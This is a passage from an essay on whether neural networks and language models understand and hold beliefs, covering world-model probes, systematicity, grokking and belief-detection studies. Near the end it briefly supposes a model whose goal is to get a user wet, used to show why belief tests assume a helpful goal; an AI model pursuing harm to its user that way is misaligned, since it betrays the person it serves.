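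In the networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, researchers could reliably read the taxi's position for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, and these networks almost never coped with frequent detours. For these networks, the internal evidence supports the original criticism.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network might also predict a situation well without learning anything it can apply to a new question about it. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's theory explained those shapes and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets. In new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

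They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A learner that already used this law should need few examples. The researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces for our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

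The researchers trained the network further on forces in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

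This comparison may be a little unfair because a light planet follows almost the same path as a heavier one that starts in the same way, so the transformer may not have been able to work out the planets' masses from their positions. But a planet's mass stays the same as it moves closer to the sun, so missing information about mass does not easily explain why the formula leaves out distance. The network seems to have learned patterns that predict orbits rather than a general law of force. Knowing the shapes of orbits, as Kepler did, would be enough for the original task.

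Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello when they took networks trained to predict legal moves and trained them further to report the whole board. Even when the reported board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. In new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Like Brodjian and colleagues' results, these suggest that a network may have a model that is good enough for its training task but leaves out whatever that task never required.

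### Chess against a hostile opponent

Researchers who choose test cases at random may miss the situations in which a network's shortcuts fail. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such situations in chess. They trained 24 transformers, using six collections of games and four training methods. On new games from the same collections, the networks with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time.

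In the main test, an opponent played White against each network, starting from 1,000 openings taken from the network's training games. The opponent chose the legal moves that made an illegal reply most likely, and won if the network made a single illegal move. It won 97 per cent of games against the network trained by ordinary next-token prediction on ten million random games, and just under 40 per cent against a similar network trained on 16 million human games. But when games against the second network began with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening, the figure rose to 86 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity think this network had seemed reliable because its games usually stayed close to the kinds of position in its training data.

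The gap between these figures and the rate of 99.75 per cent is less surprising than it looks, because each game gives the network many chances to fail. A network that made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time would still make an illegal one in about 13 per cent of games if it had to move 70 times. The standard is also very strict, since Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound only if it never makes an illegal move in any possible game. Even a person who knows the rules of chess may occasionally break them in a confusing position. The results therefore show that none of the 24 networks applies the rules perfectly, but some may still have a partial or unreliable model of the board.

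Balogh and Jelasity also fitted probes to read the board from the networks' last layer. They found that when a network predicted an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, as if the network had the right information but did not use it. They conclude that the board has little causal role in most of the networks' predictions. However, the last layer is a poor place to look for it, since a network may have used the board in an earlier layer. In the taxi network, for example, edits to the represented position worked best at layer 11 of 48.

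### From small networks to current language models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained for a single task, which makes it easier to know what was in their training data. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined every seat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set. It scored only 0.21 on the compression test. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

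Current models also produce results that nobody had found before. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of connections with the lowest total weight that links every point in a network, such as the cheapest set of cables joining every town in a region. Their method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that the three researchers credited the main ideas to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work.

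The model cannot have retrieved this solution whole from memory, because nobody had written it down. A new solution is better evidence against stored answers than a high score on questions that resemble the training data, but it does not show which internal mechanism produced the ideas. The model may have represented networks of points and used that representation to predict which steps would work. It may instead have tried many variations on known techniques and discarded the ones that failed when it checked them in writing. Philosophers also disagree about how far recombining familiar concepts amounts to understanding.

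The algorithm's generality does not show that the model understands it either. The algorithm finds the lowest-weight connections in every network, but a model might produce it without being able to tell how it would have to change for a slightly different problem. Researchers could test this by changing the rules, for instance by making every connection one-way, and asking the model which steps of the proof no longer hold. Correct answers to many such questions would be good evidence that the model understands why the algorithm works, even if nobody yet knew how the model does so.

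## Does understanding require systematic and unified knowledge?

A model could answer many questions about changed rules correctly by using a separate trick for each kind of change. If understanding means grasping how things are connected, such a model would lack some understanding, however well it scored. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument that associative neural networks do not explain how our thoughts are connected to one another.

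### John loves Mary

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this systematicity by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of reusable parts. A mind that builds the first thought from JOHN, LOVES and MARY can build the second from the same parts.

An associative network need not work this way. If it has one node for each whole thought, nothing ties the node for "John loves Mary" to a node for "Mary loves John", so training could produce one without the other. If it has one node for each concept instead, the same three nodes are active for both thoughts, and the network has no way to represent who loves whom. A designer could add a way to track each concept's place in the thought, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would say the network then merely implements a system of symbols. Millière and Buckner describe this as a dilemma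 for those who explain the mind by neural networks: either their networks fail to capture systematicity, or they capture it by implementing the rival theory.

The philosopher Gareth Evans had made a stronger claim in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his generality constraint, someone who can think that John is happy must also be able to think that John is tall, if they have the concept of being tall, and that Mary is happy, if they can think about Mary. The constraint covers only combinations that make sense, so it doesn't require anyone to be able to think that John is a prime number. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact about minds that needs explaining, whereas Evans treated generality as part of what it is to have a thought. If Evans is right, a creature is not thinking that John is happy if the parts of its internal state for "John is happy" could never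 combine with anything else.

Paul Smolensky replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that a network can represent who does what without using symbols. In a simple version of the idea, the network has one number for each pairing of a person with a role:

| | John as lover | John as loved | Mary as lover | Mary as loved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

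Smolensky's method produces these numbers by multiplying a vector for the person by a vector for the role, so it can put a new person into either role without a new rule. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of such a code, unlike symbols, do not act as separate causes, and that nothing forces a network to use such a code. The second point seems right, but training can produce related codes without anyone designing them. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity by adding the same abstract vector, a "binding ID", to both.

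The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a grammar that allows JOHN only before LOVES and MARY only after it. That system would have reusable parts, but it could represent only that John loves Mary, not that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore need a further assumption about which grammars minds have, just as their opponents need one about which codes networks learn.

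Other critics think Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic thought is. Baboons react more strongly to recorded calls that imply that a low-ranking female has threatened a higher-ranking one. They may be able to represent either of two females as dominant, but unable to combine DOMINANT with most of their other concepts. Peter Carruthers argues that Evans's constraint is too strict even for people, and that to have a concept, a creature only needs to be able to combine it with some of its other concepts. People also find some combinations much harder than others that follow the same rule. "The rat the cat chased escaped" is easy to follow, but most readers lose track of "The rat the cat the dog bit chased escaped". If human thought is only partly systematic, a network can lack perfect systematicity and still be a good model of it, though the systematicity that thought does have still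 needs to be explained.

### Learning to combine new words

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, 2023) compared people with a transformer on a small invented language. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples that paired instructions made of nonsense words with rows of coloured circles. "Dax" stood for a red circle, "dax fep" for three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" for green, red, green. "Zup" appeared only on its own, with a yellow circle. The participants then had to translate ten new instructions. Someone who had worked out what "fep" means would translate "zup fep" as three yellow circles.

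The transformer had practised on many other invented languages, each with different meanings, so it could succeed only by working out each language from its examples. About 81 per cent of people's answers followed the rules exactly, as did 82 per cent of the network's. The network also made mistakes like people's, such as giving one circle for every word, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training.

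Critics found that the network failed on trivial variations of what it had learned. Millière and Buckner report that its success depended on which labels were paired with which meanings, and that it could not handle more repetitions than its training examples contained. They point out that people are not perfectly systematic either, so the dispute is partly about whether a network has to match an ideal symbol system or an actual person.

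Standard transformers have had mixed results in such tests. They handle familiar words in new positions almost perfectly, but an early study found that they failed almost completely when the test required a new structure, such as a phrase nested more deeply than any in training. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of this failure to accidental patterns in the training data, and performance improved significantly when the researchers removed them. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them.

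High scores do not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They could accept that a network can represent both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, because they argued that a different training history could just as easily have produced a network that represented only one. A perfect score would refute the claim that networks cannot combine concepts systematically, which is already hard to defend now that a model has supplied the main ideas for a new minimum spanning tree algorithm. But the score would not explain why the network was systematic. To explain that, researchers need to find out why training produces a general mechanism instead of a list of cases, and they have largely done so for one very small network.

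### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use that network as their example of the highest of three tiers of understanding. Each tier connects things that a system could otherwise treat separately:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the different appearances of one thing. A model has it if a single feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in any language or picture.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as where the bridge is, while others change, such as the board that Othello-GPT tracks.
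- **Principled understanding** connects facts to a rule that generates them, so that the system no longer has to store each one.

The second tier is the least secure, at least for fixed facts. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a model can recall where the bridge is through a learned weight that connects its feature for the bridge to one for "in San Francisco". This looks much like the link between PARIS and FRANCE that critics call mere association. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that "in San Francisco" is a property, which is true or false of the bridge. This works only if the model uses "in San Francisco" as a property, for example by inferring that the bridge is in California.

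A compact rule is harder to mistake for a set of links. Language models contain a simple mechanism, the induction head, that completes repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Michael Jordan" and "Michael" appears again, one attention head has marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and a second head uses this mark to find "Jordan" and make it more likely as the next word. The mechanism also works for random sequences that never occurred in training, so it does not depend on any link between "Michael" and "Jordan". But it only copies, and Beckmann and Queloz do not count it as principled understanding.

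### Adding on a circle

Their main example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and dividing 14 by 12 leaves 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps round at 113 instead of 12. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

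The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. By then it was treating addition as rotation. The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is a turn of 30 degrees:

1. Turn each number into an angle, and record the angle's cosine and sine. Nine becomes 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five becomes 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
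2. Combine the two angles by means of two standard identities, where w is the angle for one step:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 9 + 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). Two o'clock scores 1, one o'clock and three o'clock score 0.87, and eight o'clock scores −1.

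The method never has to subtract 12, because a turn of 420° ends at the same point as a turn of 60°.

With 113 numbers, one step is only about 3.2°, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network solved this problem by using five circles at once. On these circles, one step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five count equally, the scores are:

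| Distance from the right answer | ×14 | ×35 | ×41 | ×42 | ×52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 11 | −0.65 | −0.83 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.3 |

An answer that is off by 11 gets an almost perfect score on the third circle, but the first two circles lower its total score. Only the right answer gets a full score on every circle.

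Nanda and colleagues found the first evidence for this method in the weights. The numbers' encodings consisted almost entirely of waves at 6 of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of these. The output weights used ten quantities computed from the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. On the first circle, the main terms of the cosine quantity were 44.6 × cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 × sin(wa)sin(wb), which is very nearly a multiple of the first identity. The identities accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in each of the ten quantities.

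The researchers then removed the five frequencies, which reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of five cosines, the loss on new sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These results give the explanation unusually strong support for a claim about what a network has learned, and they suggest that the parts of the network it leaves out contribute only noise.

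Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on pictures of numbers also used waves and these identities. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve the task with other algorithms, so correct answers alone would not have shown that a network used this one.

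### Why the improvement looks sudden

Researchers call this late jump in generalisation grokking, after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for a deep and alien kind of understanding. The mechanism behind the jump developed gradually, although the name suggests a flash of insight.

Nanda and colleagues showed this by testing the network at many points in training, once with only the five frequencies and once with everything else. They found that the network first memorises the training sums, then develops the general method while its accuracy on new sums stays low. Its accuracy on new sums rises sharply only in a third phase, when it loses the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised material, which adds noise that obscures the right answer to a new sum until training has removed most of that material.

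The memorised answers disappear because of weight decay, which pushes every weight towards zero during training, so that a weight stays large only if it helps enough to offset the push. Storing thousands of separate answers takes more weight than storing one method that produces them all. The networks did not grok when they were trained without weight decay or a similar pressure.

This is the sort of explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. After grokking, the network can add any of its numbers to any other, in either order, and the same thing happened from five random starting points. The architecture alone does not guarantee this, because without weight decay the same architecture only memorises, but the architecture, task and training procedure together produce it reliably. If people also owe some of their systematicity to learning, it is hard to see why only a guarantee from the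 architecture would do, though Fodor and Pylyshyn could insist on one.

### Many small rules

Language models are trained on far more varied material, and their arithmetic is less tidy. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, another computed that it ends in 5, and a third that its last two digits are 95. Together they produced the answer, 95. In a 2025 study of several models, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics", each of which helps with some sums, rather than on memorised sums or one general rule.

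The same mixture occurs elsewhere. Othello-GPT represents the board internally, but it also has neurons that track how late it is in the game and favour moves that are common at that stage. When a prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway in Claude 3.5 makes every sport a more likely answer because the prompt mentions sport, while another responds to the name and favours basketball.

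Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for this mixture across whole models by measuring how much small changes to different weights raise the average loss. A change raises the average much more when many inputs depend on the weight than when only a few do. When the researchers removed components that matter only for a few inputs, the models became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but mostly kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text they were given. So models seem to have general mechanisms that can work without much of the memorised material, although "general" here means only that many inputs use them.

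General mechanisms do not always determine a model's answer, however. Two studies from 2025 found that language models have a mechanism that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but that other mechanisms, which respond to what the sentences are about, can override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. People make the same mistake, but they can often set the absurdity aside if someone reminds them that only the form matters. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models mostly lack such central control over their mechanisms. They conclude that we cannot tell from a model's success, even across many tasks, whether it used a unifying principle or many shallow rules.

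### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often understand things, but in pieces. On this account, a system understands some property of a target, such as the sum of two numbers, if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
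- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target. In a neural network, these include the rules that turn numbers into tokens and outputs into answers.
- The system itself can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn explains memorising in terms of compression. Let L(D) be the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data if

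L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

In the modular-addition experiment, the training set has about 3,830 sums, and each answer is one of 113 numbers, which takes about 6.8 bits to record. Listing all the answers therefore takes about 26,000 bits. The rule "add, then take the remainder after dividing by 113" is much shorter and gives every answer.

Compression is not enough for understanding, because a classifier that recognises animals by the scenery behind them also compresses its training data. Freeborn therefore also requires that predictions stay the same when irrelevant features change. A classifier that identifies a cow in a meadow should still identify one on a beach. The wider the range of changes it can handle, the more it understands.

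These conditions are easy to meet. A pocket calculator seems to satisfy all four for addition, yet few people would say it understands addition. This example limits what we can conclude about a network that meets the conditions, but it does not refute the account, which Freeborn offers as a deliberately thin notion of understanding that others can build on.

In one of Freeborn's examples, a network learns to find the hole in a ring-shaped surface, although its training data describe only individual points. Freeborn treats the code that extracts the surface and counts its holes as part of the system, but a footnote describes the extraction as the human investigator's tool. If the footnote is right, the network supplies an accurate surface without working out how many holes it has, and the example fails the fourth condition.

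In the more useful planetary example, Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's records of Mars. The first fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured real patterns, such as Mars's apparent backward loops, but had no model of the orbit. The second could only adjust the features of an ellipse. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, or departure from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. But Kepler's main discovery was that the orbit is an ellipse, and Freeborn had supplied this in advance.

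Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that networks usually end up more like the first system, with a patchwork of rules that each work in their own region. One reason is that large networks have enough capacity for such a patchwork. Another is that gradient descent improves a network step by step, so it tends to reach a patchwork before anything more unified. A third is that once the patchwork predicts well, the loss puts little pressure on the network to change. In modular addition, weight decay added that pressure, and a simple rule was also available.

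This plausibly explains why fragments are common, but Freeborn's four examples cannot show how common they are. Three are mainly examples of success, and the evidence for fragments in larger networks comes from other researchers' studies of particular tasks. Freeborn also leaves a full treatment of language models for later work.

### Do fragments count against understanding?

Freeborn thinks that fragmented knowledge usually reduces understanding rather than ruling it out, because much human understanding is fragmented too. A physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and her skill might fail on the Moon, but it would be strange to say she has no grasp of how balls move.

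A fragment of knowledge can amount to partial understanding or to none, depending on what the fragment is about. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, so a model that uses this fact has understood something about addition, though not much. A classifier that identifies cows by the meadows around them has learned something about photographs but nothing about cows. Many such shortcuts together might produce excellent scores without any understanding of animals.

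The connections between fragments of knowledge matter even when every fragment tracks something real. Freeborn borrows the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's distinction between unified theories, in which evidence for one part supports the others, and "monstrous" theories, which merely join unrelated claims. Before grokking, the network's answer to 55 + 71 was independent of its answer to 56 + 71. Afterwards, both came from the same method, so a correct answer to one was a reason to expect a correct answer to the other. If understanding requires connections, a system that held only unconnected claims, all of them accurate, would have no understanding of the subject as a whole.

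Chen and colleagues explain why people may still disagree about how deeply a system understands. If depth depends on the system's internal model, a model whose principles are more fundamental is deeper, as Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's. If depth depends on ability, the system that succeeds in a wider range of situations understands more. The modular-addition network does well by the first standard because it uses one method for all its sums, but very badly by the second because it cannot count apples or add modulo 114. A language model may use several rough methods for one sum, yet it can apply the answer to prices, ages and dates. It would be a mistake to rank the two systems on a single scale.

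The syllogisms are a more serious problem than the addition because the model's mechanisms conflict. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, its mechanisms support the same answer, much as a person might check a calculation against an estimate. When a model rejects a valid argument because its premises are absurd, the model has a mechanism that follows the logical form but doesn't act on the result. It resembles a student who knows a rule but often forgets to apply it. We would normally say that she understands the rule imperfectly, rather than not at all. Researchers could measure how imperfect a model's understanding is by giving it problems on which its mechanisms produce different answers, and recording how often the general mechanism prevails and whether a reminder to consider only the form changes the outcome.

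## What would make a state of a language model a belief?

A language model that answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia must contain that information in some form, but an atlas also contains it and has no beliefs. Representationalists and interpretationists disagree about what else the model needs in order to believe that Canberra is the capital, so they look for different evidence.

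A representationalist requires an internal state that has this content and functions as a belief, and therefore looks inside the network. An interpretationist requires the model to behave as a rational agent with this belief would, so the evidence is a wide range of behaviour, such as sending a tourist who wants to see the Australian parliament to Canberra and marking "Sydney" wrong in a pupil's quiz. Lederman and Mahowald explain the idea with someone who buys a cup of coffee. We can explain the purchase by saying that the person wants coffee and believes that buying some is the best way to get it. Cell biology might also predict the purchase, but that explanation is far more complex and gains too little accuracy about what the person would do in other circumstances to justify the complexity. For an interpretationist, to have beliefs is to be predictable in this way.

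### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act and feel in certain ways, whatever mechanism in the brain is responsible. Schwitzgebel thinks that the dispositions of a believer include conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. Since people will probably disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, he defines "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

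- it consistently says so when someone asks;
- it often says so when the fact bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies something that plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from this and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets evidence to the contrary.

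In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed cobalt as number 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He denied that the model had a belief* on this question, but thought that models of the time probably did believe* that Paris is the capital of France. He doesn't require perfect consistency, since people don't achieve it either. Those models are now old, so the example is more useful for showing how to apply the conditions than for judging current systems.

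Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as a believer's, whether or not it has a real belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, Weizenbaum's early chatbot, would then have a quasi-desire to know more about its users, although it seems to differ in kind from a language model. Conditions like Schwitzgebel's partly answer this objection. ELIZA asks about a user's father because the word "father" has appeared, but it can't draw any conclusion from the reply, so attributing a desire to know more helps predict little else about its behaviour.

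### Four standards for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour work badly on language models. An experimenter can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by asking them to choose one and paying them a dollar if it is true. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and edit its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four standards for such a state, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

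| Standard | What it requires | A state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It responds to famous place names, and so marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true |
| Coherence | It treats negations, rephrasings and combinations of sentences consistently | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
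| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject | High activity means "true" for cities but "false" for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it as one relies on a belief | It tracks truth perfectly, but changing it has no effect on what the model writes |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because a model's beliefs should help to explain its success. They compare identifying those beliefs to interpreting a stranger who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter has to start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assume that the stranger is mostly right about them. Once researchers can reliably read a model's beliefs about settled facts, they can use the same method to look for false beliefs.

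But accuracy on a set of test sentences is not enough. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences without negations. Herrmann and Levinstein found that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because a state that marked whatever would be true if Sydney were the capital of Australia could be consistent without being a belief about the actual world.

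Uniformity is the most debatable of the four, because it is partly a convenience for researchers. A model might represent truths about cities quite differently from truths about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though it would lack a single belief-like representation.

### The truth direction

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in activation space. One way to find such a direction is to subtract averages:

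truth direction = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

A statement is then classified as true if the model's activations for it lie far enough along this direction. The claim that the direction represents truth depends on whether it also separates true from false statements on other subjects.

To test whether the wording of the statements could explain the results, Garg trained classifiers only on their letter and word sequences. These text-only classifiers were 97 to 99 per cent accurate on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, so a probe's success on those statements is weak evidence that it detects more than wording. Testing transfer to a different kind of statement is more informative. Text-only classifiers trained on number comparisons were at chance (49 per cent) when judging whether a Spanish word had a given English meaning,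 while the published probes were 97 per cent accurate. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, the text-only classifiers were 50 per cent accurate on negated statements about translations, while the probes were 96 to 99 per cent accurate.

The wording Garg measured therefore can't explain the transfer. The probes meet the accuracy standard on these statements and show some uniformity across subjects. But most competent people also accept the true statements about translation, so the direction could track what is generally accepted instead of what is true.

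There is also some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the best direction for plain statements about cities could differ from the best one for negated statements about cities. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests that models use two directions, a general one and one that is sensitive to whether the statement is negated. A simplified example shows how this could mislead a probe:

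| Statement | General direction | Direction that reverses with negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on plain statements could learn the sum, which perfectly separates the true ones from the false ones but is useless for negated statements. Something like this may have happened to Azaria and Mitchell's probes. If so, the probes read the wrong state, and the models may still have had a more general one.

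Marks and Tegmark tested for use by asking a model whether a statement was true or false and editing its activations along the truth direction. The edits could change the model's answer, but so could edits to a state that only controlled the choice between the words "true" and "false". Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a broader test. Suppose a user is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper.

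Even this prediction assumes that the model's goal is to help the user. A model whose goal was to get the user wet would also rely on a true belief about umbrellas, but it would recommend something else. Beliefs are therefore harder to test than Othello-GPT's internal board, where the rules of the game determine which moves should be legal after an edit.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models predicts their behaviour, without looking inside them. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, a single number z between 0 and 1 should predict its answers to every question that depends on this. Smolin and Wilder call z a latent variable because they infer it from the answers instead of observing it. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

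logit(probability of "yes") = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model responds to that particular prompt, and βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, for example, the model says "yes" 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2, and 94 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. When a prompt asks for a probability directly, they assume that the reported numbers scatter around z. These restrictions are essential, because with a complicated enough formula, the digits of a single number could encode 16 unrelated answers.

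The study covered three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- **Medicine:** should a patient described in an American health survey have a test for chronic kidney disease?
- **Werewolf:** in a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, is a certain player the werewolf?
- **Social science:** which of two experimental conditions will produce the higher average result?

For each case, the researchers gave a model 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a verbal scale and one as a choice between ranges. One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to test the patient. The other 12 presented four decision rules, each in three versions. One version of a rule might be to answer "yes" if the probability is above 20 per cent. Another might specify that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. The third might offer a bet that wins 4 points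 if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. At probability p, the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.2. So all three versions call for the same choice from anyone who maximises expected points.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula separately for each of nine models in each domain. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which is roughly how often the predictions put cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and z explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate even when the researchers presented the decision in ways, or tested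 whole domains, that they had not used to fit the formula. Adding a second latent number brought no detectable improvement.

The answer to one plain request for a probability was almost as useful as all the other answers together. For the best models, it gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full set.

For interpretationists, this is about as direct as evidence about decisions of this kind can be. A model that answered each prompt by a separate trick would be unlikely to give answers that one number predicts so well. But one number also predicts all three behaviours of a thermometer that controls a display, an alarm and a door lock, and few people would say the thermometer has beliefs. The models did more than the thermometer does, since they had to work out from the wording what each prompt required. Still, z summarises the models' answers, and the study does not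 show that any single internal state corresponds to it. The main tests also concern only one proposition per case, so they do not show whether a model would combine its estimate of kidney disease with its other beliefs, or revise the estimate sensibly after a new blood test. Smolin and Wilder note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### How much inconsistency is too much?

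Models are less reliable when they report why they chose something. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They used each model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, while drug B is two levels better on safety and one on durability. A totals 1.5 and B totals 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, so the predicted choice is B, with safety contributing most.

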